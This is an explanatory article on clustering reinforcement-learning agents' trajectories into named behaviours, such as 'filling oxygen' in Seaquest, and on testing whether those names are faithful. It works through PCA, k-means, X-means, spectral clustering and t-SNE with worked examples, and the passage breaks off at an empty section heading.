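# Clustering a reinforcement-learning agent's trajectories into named behaviours, and testing whether the names are faithful

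## What does a named cluster of behaviour claim about an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it try actions in some environment and giving it a numerical reward when they turn out well. Over many attempts, the program learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Such programs play video games and steer simulated robots, but large neural networks produce their choices, and people can't simply read the reasons for those choices from the network's numbers. Some researchers therefore start from the behaviour. They record the program at play, cut the recordings into short pieces, use an algorithm to group similar pieces into *clusters*, and give each cluster a name, or *label*, such as "filling oxygen". It is not obvious what such a label justifies believing about the program.

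*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *agent* is the system that acts. At each time step it has some information about its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The agent picks actions by a rule called its *policy*, written π. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s). Training aims to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and, where logged, rewards from one stretch of play. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

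In *online* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from data it generates by acting in its environment, so its training data changes as its behaviour does. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, often of other agents, and acts in the environment only afterwards. The difference matters here because a researcher can sort a fixed set of recordings into clusters and remove clusters from it. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) limits its method to offline learning and leaves online learning for later work.

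### Seaquest

Seaquest, a game for the Atari 2600 console, is a good example. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the documentation of Gym, a software library of games for this kind of research, the submarine's oxygen falls at a constant rate, and it has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The agent has 18 actions: do nothing, fire, move in one of eight directions, or move and fire at once. Its state is usually the last few frames of the screen, since a single frame does not show which way a shark is swimming.

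*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes how the result of surfacing depends on the number of divers aboard. With six, the player earns a bonus. With one to five, the tank refills without a bonus. With none, the player loses a life. Whether going up for air saves the submarine or loses a life therefore depends on whether a diver is aboard, a detail shown in a few pixels.

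Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recorded Seaquest trajectories into segments of 30 steps and got eight clusters. They named one "Filling Oxygen" and others "Submarine Bursts" and "Fighting with Head Out". Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and got ten clusters from Seaquest, one of which they also called "Filling oxygen". Their other names include "Moving left", "Agent killed" and "Firing randomly from same location". "Moving left" describes a motion and "Agent killed" an outcome. "Filling oxygen" can describe a change in the gauge, but most people will take it to describe a purpose.

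### Why highlighted pixels are not enough

Saulières sorts explanations of agents by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of play, or the whole policy. A common tool for explaining single actions is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the choice. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a network called VisionMask to draw these maps. In one Seaquest frame, where the submarine is about to dive with a full tank, VisionMask assigns 53.51% of the importance to the oxygen bar.

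A heat map is informative about one moment, but an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes about fifteen decisions a second, and a stack of several thousand maps does not show how it plays. People who ask about an agent tend to want a description like "it fights near the surface and goes up when the air runs low". A map also shows which pixels are influential but not what the network does with them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the table-tennis game Pong. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, yet the agent works out the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball.

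Another reason to study trajectories is that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, according to *TREX* (2026). In ordinary machine learning, one can ask which individual training examples produced an output, but for an agent the natural unit is a stretch of play. Saliency maps can still be useful, and Deshmukh and colleagues present their own method as a complement to them.

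Grouping play into named styles began with human players, to help game designers, before it was applied to artificial agents. *Unsupervised Modelling of Player Style with LDA* (Gow, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2012) extracted traits such as cautiousness from the logs of two games, then clustered players of one of them into types. It cites an earlier study by Drachen and colleagues of 1,365 complete playthroughs of *Tomb Raider: Underworld*, which sorted players into Veterans, Solvers, Pacifists and Runners. That study logged six quantities: completion time, use of the help function, total deaths, and deaths caused by opponents, by the environment and by falling. None of these measures how often a player attacked anyone, so the name "Pacifist" went somewhat beyond the data. Gow and colleagues treated their own results as hypotheses about style for designers to check by other means, which with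 human players can include asking them.

### Four claims in one label

Someone who points to a moment of Seaquest and explains it with the label "filling oxygen" may be making any of four claims.

1. **Resemblance.** The segments in this cluster look alike: in each of them the submarine is at the surface and the gauge is rising.
2. **Prediction.** Knowing that the label applies, one can tell what the agent will do next.
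3. **Cause.** The agent acts this way because its oxygen is low.
4. **Training.** The agent learned this decision from training data of this kind.

The four claims are easy to confuse because all of them would hold for a sensible agent, but the resemblance claim can be true while the other three are false. Suppose an agent heads for the surface whenever enemies crowd the water around it, and ignores its gauge. It usually has a diver aboard, so the tank usually refills as a side effect. The recordings repeatedly show a submarine at the surface with its gauge climbing, so the resemblance claim is true. But forecasts based on the "refilling" label fail in just the cases where the gauge and the enemies favour different actions. The agent stays down when its tank is almost empty and no enemies are nearby, and it surfaces with a full tank when three sharks close in. The causal claim is also false,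 because the enemies drive the decision. If the agent learned to flee upwards from recordings of submarines that hit a shark and exploded, the training claim is false too, because the agent would still surface after being retrained without any of the refilling segments.

In ordinary play, this agent's label might never look wrong. If enemies are rarely absent for long, the agent surfaces often enough to keep its tank filled.

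Zahavy and colleagues found a case partly like this invented one in a real agent, a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They grouped the agent's states by the network's internal activity, and several groups showed refuelling. In one, the submarine it controlled ran its oxygen down to a critical level before going up for air. In another, it went up without having used its oxygen first. The name "filling oxygen" would suit both groups, since both show a tank filling, but adding "because oxygen is low" would suit only the first. They also separated out refuelling that happens before an episode begins, which no earlier decision in that episode can have caused.

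The divers further complicate the causal claim, because low oxygen alone did not lead this agent to refill. When its oxygen was falling and it had no diver aboard, it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting, having learned not to surface completely. A more accurate label would be something like "refilling when oxygen is low and a diver is aboard", though even that would leave out the early trips.

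### Plausible and faithful

A label is *plausible* when people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the agent. It is *faithful* when its causal claim is true, meaning that it correctly states what the agent's decisions depend on. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness, because people judge a label by what they would be doing in the agent's place. For example, a human player who surfaces in Seaquest is usually short of air, so people may find the label "surfacing for air" convincing even if the agent surfaces for another reason.

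Zuo and colleagues measured both the plausibility and the faithfulness of their saliency maps. To measure plausibility, they showed 63 people nine decisions with the corresponding maps and asked, yes or no, whether the explanation matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. More than 89% found the maps helpful. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the parts of the screen that a map left dark with plain background, gave the altered picture back to the agent, and checked whether it still chose the same action. In Seaquest it did so 99.6% of the time. The people in the study could not have judged faithfulness, because they had only the picture and their own idea of the game. If they had been shown the Pong maps, in which the ball is brightly lit, they would probably have approved of those too.

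### What evidence each claim needs

Looking at the segments is enough to check a claim of resemblance, provided one looks at more than a few chosen examples. Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate three of their eight Seaquest clusters with sample segments, which do fit the names. A stricter check would give people randomly drawn, unlabelled segments and see whether they sort them the same way the algorithm did. Even resemblance can be hard to establish. Rishav and colleagues gave the name "exploration variety" to three separate Seaquest clusters, and they admit that the meaning of some clusters in another game is hard to verify by eye. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) raises the same concern about the clusters of Deshmukh and colleagues.

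Testing the prediction claim requires forecasting the agent's actions in play that wasn't used to form or name the clusters, then comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action. Bewley and Lawry (2021) did something close to this in *TRIPLETREE*. They divided an agent's states into regions that were alike in the action taken, the expected future reward and how the state was changing, then counted how often the action predicted for a region was wrong. Their first test used a simulated vehicle on a straight road with only two possible actions, so it is weak evidence about Seaquest, but the same measure can be used there. A label must also be available before the action it is meant to predict. If an analyst can apply "filling oxygen" only after seeing the gauge go up, the label can't predict the decision to surface, even if it describes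 what followed well.

No amount of observation will settle the causal claim. Because the oxygen falls at a constant rate, a low gauge and a long time since the last refill nearly always occur together, so an agent that used memory to count steps would leave much the same recordings as one that read the gauge. Bewley and Lawry, who work only from recorded behaviour, concede that such analysis is "inherently limited". To separate the two possibilities, researchers have to make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the environment, the network or the training data, and see whether behaviour changes as the label predicts.

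Zuo and colleagues made small interventions of this kind on a Seaquest agent. When they erased half of the oxygen bar in the frame with the full tank, the agent stopped diving and moved left along the surface. We would expect this from an agent that stays up for air when it is short of it, and it is better evidence for the causal claim than any number of unedited recordings, though it comes from only one frame. In another frame, the submarine was waiting at the surface for its tank to fill, and it started to move off when they removed the rightmost part of the bar. If that part showed oxygen, the agent responded in the wrong direction by leaving with less air on display, but the response makes sense if it was the empty end of the gauge. The action depended on the bar in either case, but a faithful label also has to get the direction of that dependence right.

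The training claim needs a different experiment, which removes the cluster from the training data, trains a new agent in the same way, and compares the two agents' decisions. Deshmukh and colleagues built their method on this comparison. Across the Seaquest decisions they examined, the method attributed decisions to "Submarine Bursts" about three times as often as to "Filling Oxygen". An agent can learn from recordings of failures like these even when they look nothing like what it later does. A positive result would not establish the causal claim either, because an agent could learn to surface from thousands of segments of refilling submarines and still pick up the wrong cue.

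## How are trajectories turned into clusters?

An analyst usually cuts the trajectories into segments, describes each segment with a list of numbers, puts the numbers on comparable scales, projects them onto fewer dimensions, runs a grouping algorithm and settles on a number of groups. A choice at any of these steps, even one that seems routine, can move a segment from one cluster to another. It can therefore affect the result of removing a cluster from the training data or testing its name.

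### From recorded play to numbers

The simplest way to cut a trajectory is at fixed intervals. The 30-step segments that Deshmukh and colleagues used in Seaquest last about two seconds each, if the agent acts on every fourth frame. Fixed cuts don't depend on what the agent is doing, so a segment may be half ascent to the surface and half refuelling. Very short segments mostly show motions such as moving left, while long ones mix several activities. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) instead makes rough cuts guided by weak labels for the task, then refines them with a second model and repeated clustering.

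The analyst next describes each segment with numbers. These can be hand-made features, such as the submarine's average depth or the number of shots it fired. Such features are easy to understand, but the clusters can only reflect what someone thought to measure, which was the problem with the "Pacifists" of *Tomb Raider*.

The alternative is a learned encoder, a neural network that turns a segment into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. Researchers typically train it together with another network that reconstructs or continues the segment from those numbers. Segments with nearby embeddings count as similar. Nobody has to choose features, but the training objective still determines what information the embedding keeps. If the objective is squared error over the pixels of the screen, small objects contribute little to the error. An encoder for Seaquest can therefore leave out the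 tiny display of how many divers are aboard with almost no increase in error, even though the result of surfacing depends on that number.

Most grouping algorithms compare segments by Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences on every feature, so a feature that runs from 0 to 100 will affect the distance far more than one that runs from 0 to 10. The common remedy is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every feature a variance of 1.

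### Projection and k-means

Principal component analysis, or *PCA*, replaces the features with a smaller number of new axes along which the data vary most. Put the segments in a table X, with one row for each of the n segments and one column for each feature, and subtract each column's mean. The covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / (n − 1).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how much two features rise and fall together. The new axes are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that satisfy Cv = ℓv for some number ℓ, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, and it explains a share of the variance equal to its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. To project a segment onto this component,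 one scales v to length 1, multiplies each of the segment's centred features by the matching entry of v, and adds the products.

PCA does not group anything. For that, the standard algorithm is *k-means*, which takes a number of clusters k from the analyst and searches for the grouping with the smallest value of

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖².

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for segment i, and μ(i) is the centre, or mean, of the cluster that contains it. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm always stops, but it may not find the best grouping.

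### Six segments by hand

As an example, the table describes six invented segments of Seaquest. Depth runs from 0 at the surface to 10 at the bottom, oxygen is in tenths of a tank, and the last column gives the number of shots fired.

| Segment | Depth | Oxygen | Shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 6 |

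The means are 5, 6 and 4, so centring turns segment A into (−4, 2, −4). The squared deviations for depth are 16, 4, 1, 16, 4 and 1, which add up to 42. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 8.4. The other entries of the covariance matrix are calculated in the same way.

| | Depth | Oxygen | Shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 8.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Shots | 8 | 0 | 8.4 |

Depth and shots rise together, and oxygen is unrelated to either. The first principal component, v = (1, 0, 1)/√2, gives equal weight to depth and shots and none to oxygen. Multiplying C by v gives 16.4v, so the variance along v is 16.4, or 51% of the total of 32. The second component is oxygen alone and accounts for 47.5% of the total.

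A scores −5.7 on the first component, B and C score −2.1, E and F score 2.1, and D scores 5.7. K-means with k = 2, starting from A and D as centres, groups B and C with A and groups E and F with D, because those centres are nearer. The centres then move to −3.3 and 3.3, no assignments change, and the algorithm stops. The clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, which an analyst might name "quiet near the surface" and "fighting in deep water".

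Writing oxygen as a percentage instead of in tenths makes every oxygen figure ten times larger and the variance a hundred times larger, at 1,520, although the submarine has done nothing different. The first principal component is now oxygen, with 98.9% of the variance. C and F score −50 on it, and the other four score 20 or 30. With k = 2, the clusters become {C, F} and {A, B, D, E}, and the obvious name for the smaller one is "nearly out of air". C and F were in different clusters in the first analysis, so nobody would have thought of that name.

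### Grouping before or after the projection

The same table shows why a paper should state whether its authors grouped the segments before or after projecting them. Go back to oxygen in tenths, but run k-means on all three features. The best split is now {C, F} against the rest, with J = 85, compared with 94.7 for {A, B, C} against {D, E, F}. An analyst who groups first therefore sorts the segments by oxygen, while one who projects onto a single component first sorts them by depth and shooting, because the projection has thrown the oxygen away. (Starting from A and D, k-means would stop at the worse split even in the full space, which is why analysts run it from several starting points.)

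Many PCA plots in this literature only display clusters that an algorithm found in the full space. If our analyst groups on three features and then plots the first component, C falls exactly on B and F exactly on E, so the clusters look mixed even though C and B differ by eight tenths of a tank. Overlap in such a plot is therefore poor evidence against a cluster. A clean gap is also weaker evidence for a cluster if the algorithm worked on the plotted axes, since it placed its boundary along them.

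Standardising makes the two orders agree here, with both giving {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. I would not call that the correct answer, because the clusters still depend on which features the analyst chooses, even when the features have equal variances. Depth and shots have a correlation of 0.95, so together they act almost like a single feature counted twice. Adding an exact stand-in for low oxygen, such as the time since the last refill, would bring back the split by oxygen.

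### How many clusters?

With k-means, the analyst gets as many clusters as they ask for. *X-means* is an extension that chooses the number. It starts with a few clusters, provisionally splits each in two by running k-means on its members, and keeps a split only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = ln L − (p/2) ln n.

L is the likelihood of the data if each cluster is a round, bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds in the comparison have the same width, p is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of segments. More clusters nearly always fit the data better, so the second term penalises the extra parameters. X-means keeps splitting clusters until no split improves the fit by more than the added penalty, or until it reaches the maximum number of clusters the analyst has set.

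For the six projected scores, moving from one cluster to two raises ln L by only about 0.6, while the two extra parameters add a penalty of ln 6, or about 1.8. X-means would therefore leave the six segments in one cluster. The division into quiet and fighting segments came from asking for two clusters.

If the analyst instead cuts the play more finely and gets six near-copies of every segment, the gain in ln L grows to about 3.7. The penalty rises only to ln 36, about 3.6, so X-means accepts the split. The criterion treats every segment as independent evidence, but neighbouring pieces of one trajectory are not independent. A finer cut can therefore produce more clusters without any new behaviour. X-means also assumes that clusters are round, so it may split one long, thin cluster into several.

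### Other ways to group

A *Gaussian mixture* does not require clusters to be round and equally wide. It models the data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and covariance matrix, and gives every segment a probability of belonging to each cloud. A segment in which the submarine stops fighting and starts to rise might be 60% likely to belong to one cloud and 40% to the other, which is more informative than forcing it into either. However, the model needs many parameters. In three dimensions, each cloud needs nine numbers for its centre and covariance matrix, so two clouds would have more parameters than our table has entries.

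*DBSCAN* looks for dense regions. Instead of the number of clusters, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Segments with enough neighbours inside the radius form the core of a cluster. Clusters grow by chaining from one core segment to the next, and any segments they do not reach count as noise. The clusters can have any shape, whereas k-means separates neighbouring clusters with straight boundaries. With oxygen in tenths, a radius of 4 and a minimum of two segments (counting the segment itself), DBSCAN groups the six segments into the pairs {A, B} and {D, E} and treats C and F as noise. At a radius of 4.5, it joins the two pairs through B and E, and C and F form their own cluster. The analyst therefore has to choose a radius instead of k, and that choice depends just as much on the units.

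*Hierarchical clustering* starts with each segment in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, producing a tree that the analyst can cut at any level. The result depends on how the distance between groups is measured. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members and divides our six segments into {C, F} and the rest. Complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members and merges C and F with one of the other two pairs. Those pairs are tied, so the order of the rows in the file could determine which one is chosen. On larger datasets, single and average linkage tend to split off isolated points and leave everything else in one large cluster, according to *Clustering as a Graph Partitioning Problem*.

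*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares trajectories by the policy that could have produced them, whereas the methods above compare segments by their descriptions. Its algorithm, Policy-Guided K-means, trains one policy per cluster to imitate the trajectories in it, moves each trajectory to the policy most likely to have generated it, and repeats. Comparing policies requires only the action probabilities π(a|s) along the trajectory, because the environment's probabilities are the same for every policy and cancel out. The paper proves that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps and that conflicts between policies can leave the best grouping ambiguous.

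This approach suits a dataset that mixes several agents, but it suits the Seaquest labels less well. In Seaquest, one agent fights and refuels under a single policy, so one cluster could account for everything it does if the cluster is flexible enough.

### From codes to a graph

Rishav and colleagues reverse the usual order by first describing and grouping every time step, then placing a segment boundary wherever the group changes. A March 2025 preprint details the method for three environments: Seaquest, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and a grid world with lava and two goals. The recordings came from partly trained agents.

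They start with a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder*, or VQ-VAE, a network that compresses its input into entries from a limited list. For Seaquest, the input is a sequence of 60 steps, or about four seconds of play, and each step consists of a state and an action. The network works in three stages.

1. An encoder turns each step into an embedding z of 128 numbers. It is a transformer, a type of network that can relate each step of a sequence to the others. A mask hides later steps, so the embedding depends only on the current step and those before it.
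2. The network replaces z with the closest entry in a *codebook*, a list of learned embeddings, or codes, c₁ to c_N. The codebook has 128 codes for Seaquest and HalfCheetah and 16 for the grid world.
3. A decoder, also masked, predicts the following states from the codes.

Training minimises the squared error of the predicted states plus a weighted penalty for the distance between each embedding z and its code. One part of the penalty adjusts the encoder to move z closer to its code, and the other moves the code closer to z. This second part is very similar to the step of k-means that moves the cluster centres, so the VQ-VAE in effect runs k-means with a large k on embeddings that are still changing.

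Since each code takes in the current action as well as the current state, it could at most help to forecast the next action.

A single code is usually too fine-grained to name as a behaviour. According to the preprint, small differences in the preceding steps can give similar behaviour different codes, so the next stage merges codes. Rishav and colleagues build a graph in which every code is a node and every pair of codes is joined by a weighted link. They then apply *spectral clustering*, which cuts the graph into pieces with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

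To group the codes, the method adds the weights in the two directions between each pair to get a similarity Sᵢⱼ. It then forms the *Laplacian* matrix L = D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each code's total similarity. If each code has a number fᵢ, then fᵀLf equals the sum of Sᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all pairs, which is small when strongly linked codes have nearly equal numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues supply such numbers, and k-means groups the codes by them. The grouping therefore follows a projection, but onto the Laplacian's eigenvectors rather than principal components.

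Rishav and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to choose the number of clusters. In a graph made of k nearly separate pieces, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger, so they look for the widest gap between consecutive eigenvalues.

### A sign that seems to be wrong

Everything here depends on the weights. The preprint gives the weight from code i to code j as

wᵢⱼ = Count(cᵢ → cⱼ) + λ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

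where Count is the normalised frequency with which code j follows code i, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting transitions makes sense, because a behaviour usually lasts for many steps and its codes follow one another. The preprint acknowledges that counts alone can merge distinct behaviours that often occur in sequence, as rising and refuelling do. The distance term is there to group codes with similar embeddings.

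As printed, the formula instead strengthens the link between codes that are far apart, because it adds their squared distance to the weight. By the usual convention, given in lecture notes from Stanford University, a higher weight means that two nodes are more similar. A larger squared distance means that they are less similar.

For example, three codes P, Q and R might lie at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, with equal transition counts. The squared distances are 1 for P and Q, 81 for Q and R, and 100 for P and R. For any positive λ, the Laplacian's first nontrivial eigenvector is proportional to (9, −10, 1). Splitting these values into two clusters groups P with R, the two codes farthest apart, and leaves Q alone, even though Q is the closest code to P.

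The standard fix is to convert distances into similarities first. Chen's *Laplacian Eigenmaps* calls a graph with distances for weights a "dissimilarity graph" and computes similarities as exp(−d²/t), where d is the distance and t is a constant the user picks. Similarity is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With t = 10, P and Q have a similarity of 0.90 and R has almost none with either, so the cut correctly isolates R.

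This may be just a misprint, since the preprint's text describes the term as a similarity. If the code does use the printed formula, the damage depends on how large the distances are relative to the transition counts, and the clusters could still look sensible if the counts dominate. The version that Rishav and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025 reports that, in four environments, the method did better than trajectory-level methods on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. Those scores reflect whatever weights the program computed, so they can't show that the preprint's formula is right. Anyone who reuses the method should check the sign in the public code.

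Rishav and colleagues tuned λ by hand to get clusters that people could interpret, using 0.6 for Seaquest, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.4 for the grid world. They chose 0.4 because it gave the most clusters and the most distinct ones, though they noted that other values might also yield clusters showing some form of behaviour. The eigenvalue gap therefore determines the number of clusters only after a person has fixed the graph by choosing λ. Selecting for clusters that are easy to name will make the names more plausible, but it is no evidence that the agent's behaviour divides at those points.

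The graph also did little in the grid world, where the VQ-VAE did most of the grouping. The graph reduced 16 codes to 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters must consist of a single code. Rishav and colleagues had tried codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 codes. The reconstruction error was nearly the same for all of them, and they chose 16 because larger codebooks left more codes unused. In Seaquest, the graph had to merge 128 codes into ten clusters, so the choice of weights matters far more there.

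## Should one cluster what the agent did or what its network computed?

The clustering of the six invented segments used quantities from the game, such as depth and oxygen. Rishav and colleagues used embeddings from an encoder trained on recordings of agents. Researchers can also cluster the agent's *activations*, the numbers its own network computes as it turns the screen image into an action. Any of these inputs could produce a cluster that people would name "filling oxygen", but the name would describe something different in each case. It would describe what happened in the game if the inputs were game quantities, and stretches of play that the encoder compresses in a similar way if they were embeddings. The name would describe something inside the agent only if the inputs were activations.

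### What each input can show

Analysts can compute game features for any player, including humans and scripted bots. These features usually come from the game's internal records, so they may include information the agent never had and omit cues it relied on, such as the enemies that prompt it to surface.

A separate encoder has no access to the agent's computation. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) trained one on recordings of a small strategy game and ran k-means on the embeddings. One cluster grouped different agents that had all lost to an early attack before they could build anything, so what looked like a style of play reflected their opponents' behaviour.

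Researchers can design encoders that represent the policy more directly. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026), the embedding of an episode adjusts a shared network that predicts actions from states, so it has to capture how the agent's actions depend on the state. But the embedding still comes from the agent's recorded behaviour, not from what its network computed. If one agent reads the oxygen gauge and another counts steps, but both act alike in the recordings, their embeddings may not differ.

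Activations can separate situations that look alike in the game features, especially if the agent has a memory. They have two drawbacks, however. Each network arranges information on its own units, so an analyst can't simply pool the activations of different agents, and human players have none to record. Activations also contain differences that the agent does not use. The last hidden layer of the Seaquest network that Zahavy and colleagues studied has 512 units. Call their activations h. In a standard deep Q-network, the estimated returns of the 18 actions are

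Q = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights with 18 rows and 512 columns. A change in h that W turns into zero has no effect on any of the estimates. Since W has only 18 rows, such changes make up at least 494 of the 512 dimensions. Euclidean distance counts them all the same, so two states can be far apart in activations although the network rates every action identically. In a network with memory, a difference that has no effect now may still affect a later action.

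### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues analysed both the behaviour and the activations of their agents in the DeepMind study *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2019. The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players who are tagged by an opponent return to their own base. The agents saw only the screen and acted 15 times a second, or 4,500 times in a five-minute game. The main agent, FTW ("For The Win"), had a memory that worked at two speeds, and it won more often than strong human players.

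To study behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each agent they compared, always against two scripted bots of medium skill. They cut the games into two-second segments of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine. These included which room the agent was in, which players it could see and where each flag was. Each segment therefore consisted of 1,680 numbers.

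A *variational autoencoder* compressed each segment to 128 numbers. Its encoder outputs a distribution over possible embeddings instead of a single one, and its decoder has to reconstruct the segment from a random sample, which encourages nearby embeddings to represent similar play. Jaderberg and colleagues took the means of these distributions for 400,000 segments and fitted a Gaussian mixture with 32 components, treating each component as one behaviour. They named some of these behaviours, for example "home base defence", "teammate following" and "opponent base camping", which means waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The method uses game features and a separate encoder, and does not use the agent's own network.

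The share of play that falls into each behaviour gives a kind of fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints p and q, the study used the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for players with no behaviour in common. Human play was closest to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games. Teammate following became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Home base defence increased towards the end, as the agent's internal reward came to penalise captures by the opponents more heavily. Only agents with the two-speed memory camped in the opponents' base. The recordings are good evidence for these statements about how often each behaviour occurred, at least against one type of opponent.

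### Reading the internal state

In a separate analysis, Jaderberg and colleagues tested what information the agent's memory contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each of the resulting 200 features, they fitted a logistic regression,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

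where h is the agent's internal state, and the fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b. They used 4.5 million game situations and scored the regressions on games left out of the fitting.

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random moment when the answer is "yes" gets a higher value than a random moment when it is "no", so guessing gives 50%. For "both flags are stray" (dropped away from their bases), the FTW agent scored 91%, while a baseline agent trained only against copies of itself scored 70%. Even single units carried some information, including one that was active only when a teammate held the flag.

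Jaderberg and colleagues say that the agent "has knowledge" of a feature if the regression predicts it accurately. "Knowledge" is a generous word, because accurate prediction shows only that a simple formula can extract the information from the agent's internal state. The agent's policy may not use it.

### What t-SNE does to distances

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew the internal states on a flat map with *t-SNE*, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. For each point i, this algorithm turns the distances d to all other points into probabilities,

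p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).

It sets the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number the analyst chooses. It then computes similar probabilities from distances on the map, using 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Because this function falls off slowly, points that are only moderately far apart in the data can end up far apart on the map.

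We can therefore infer little from the width of a gap on the map. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same group and 9 if they don't. Now add 1,000 to every squared distance, as would happen if each state also had a large peculiarity unrelated to the others'. The factor exp(−1000/2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula, so it cancels. From the same starting positions, t-SNE draws the same map, although the distances are now 31.6 and 31.8 instead of 1 and 3.

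*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one can't always infer from a t-SNE map how strongly the data cluster, and that the map can't show an extreme outlier as far from everything else. This is compatible with an earlier proof, in Linderman and Steinerberger's *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters when they exist. The earlier proof doesn't show that every cluster on the map is well separated in the data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) shows with examples from real data that t-SNE can also hide strong clusters, even when its settings are tuned.

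The Capture the Flag map provides better evidence than its gaps alone. Jaderberg and colleagues coloured the points by flag status, room and whether the agent was waiting to return to play, and points of the same colour lay together even though the algorithm never used this information. The logistic regressions support the same conclusion without a map.

### Joining the two analyses

The study then marked where the agent's internal state lay on the t-SNE map during three of the behaviours. Each behaviour corresponded to particular regions of the map.

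The mixture model never used the activations, and t-SNE never used the behaviours, but activations and behaviours both depend on the situation in the game. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that the agent computes in units such as "opponent base camping". Camping takes place in the opponents' base while their flag is missing, and the map already separates internal states by room and flag status. Moments of camping would therefore lie together even if the network represented nothing about camping beyond where the agent and the flag were.

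A stricter comparison would keep the situation fixed. One could take only moments when the agent is in the opponents' base and the flag is missing, then check whether its activations predict whether it will wait or leave. If they did, the activations would contain information about camping in particular. Showing that the agent acts on that information would still require changing the activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

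Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) also studied both behaviour and network activity in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their agents looked for food and water and avoided predators in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid. The agents explored each new arena in widening loops, then began returning directly to food found earlier. A linear formula could use the 512 numbers in an agent's memory to predict its position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The researchers take this as support for long-range memory and planning. The evidence for planning is weaker, because an agent's present position and direction already help predict where it will be in fifty steps.

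The agents in these experiments were trained to report their own position as well as to survive. When they were retrained without the extra objective, the predictions fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. This suggests that the position information was useful, which marking behaviours on a map can't show. However, retraining changes the whole network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one piece of information.

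### Atari networks

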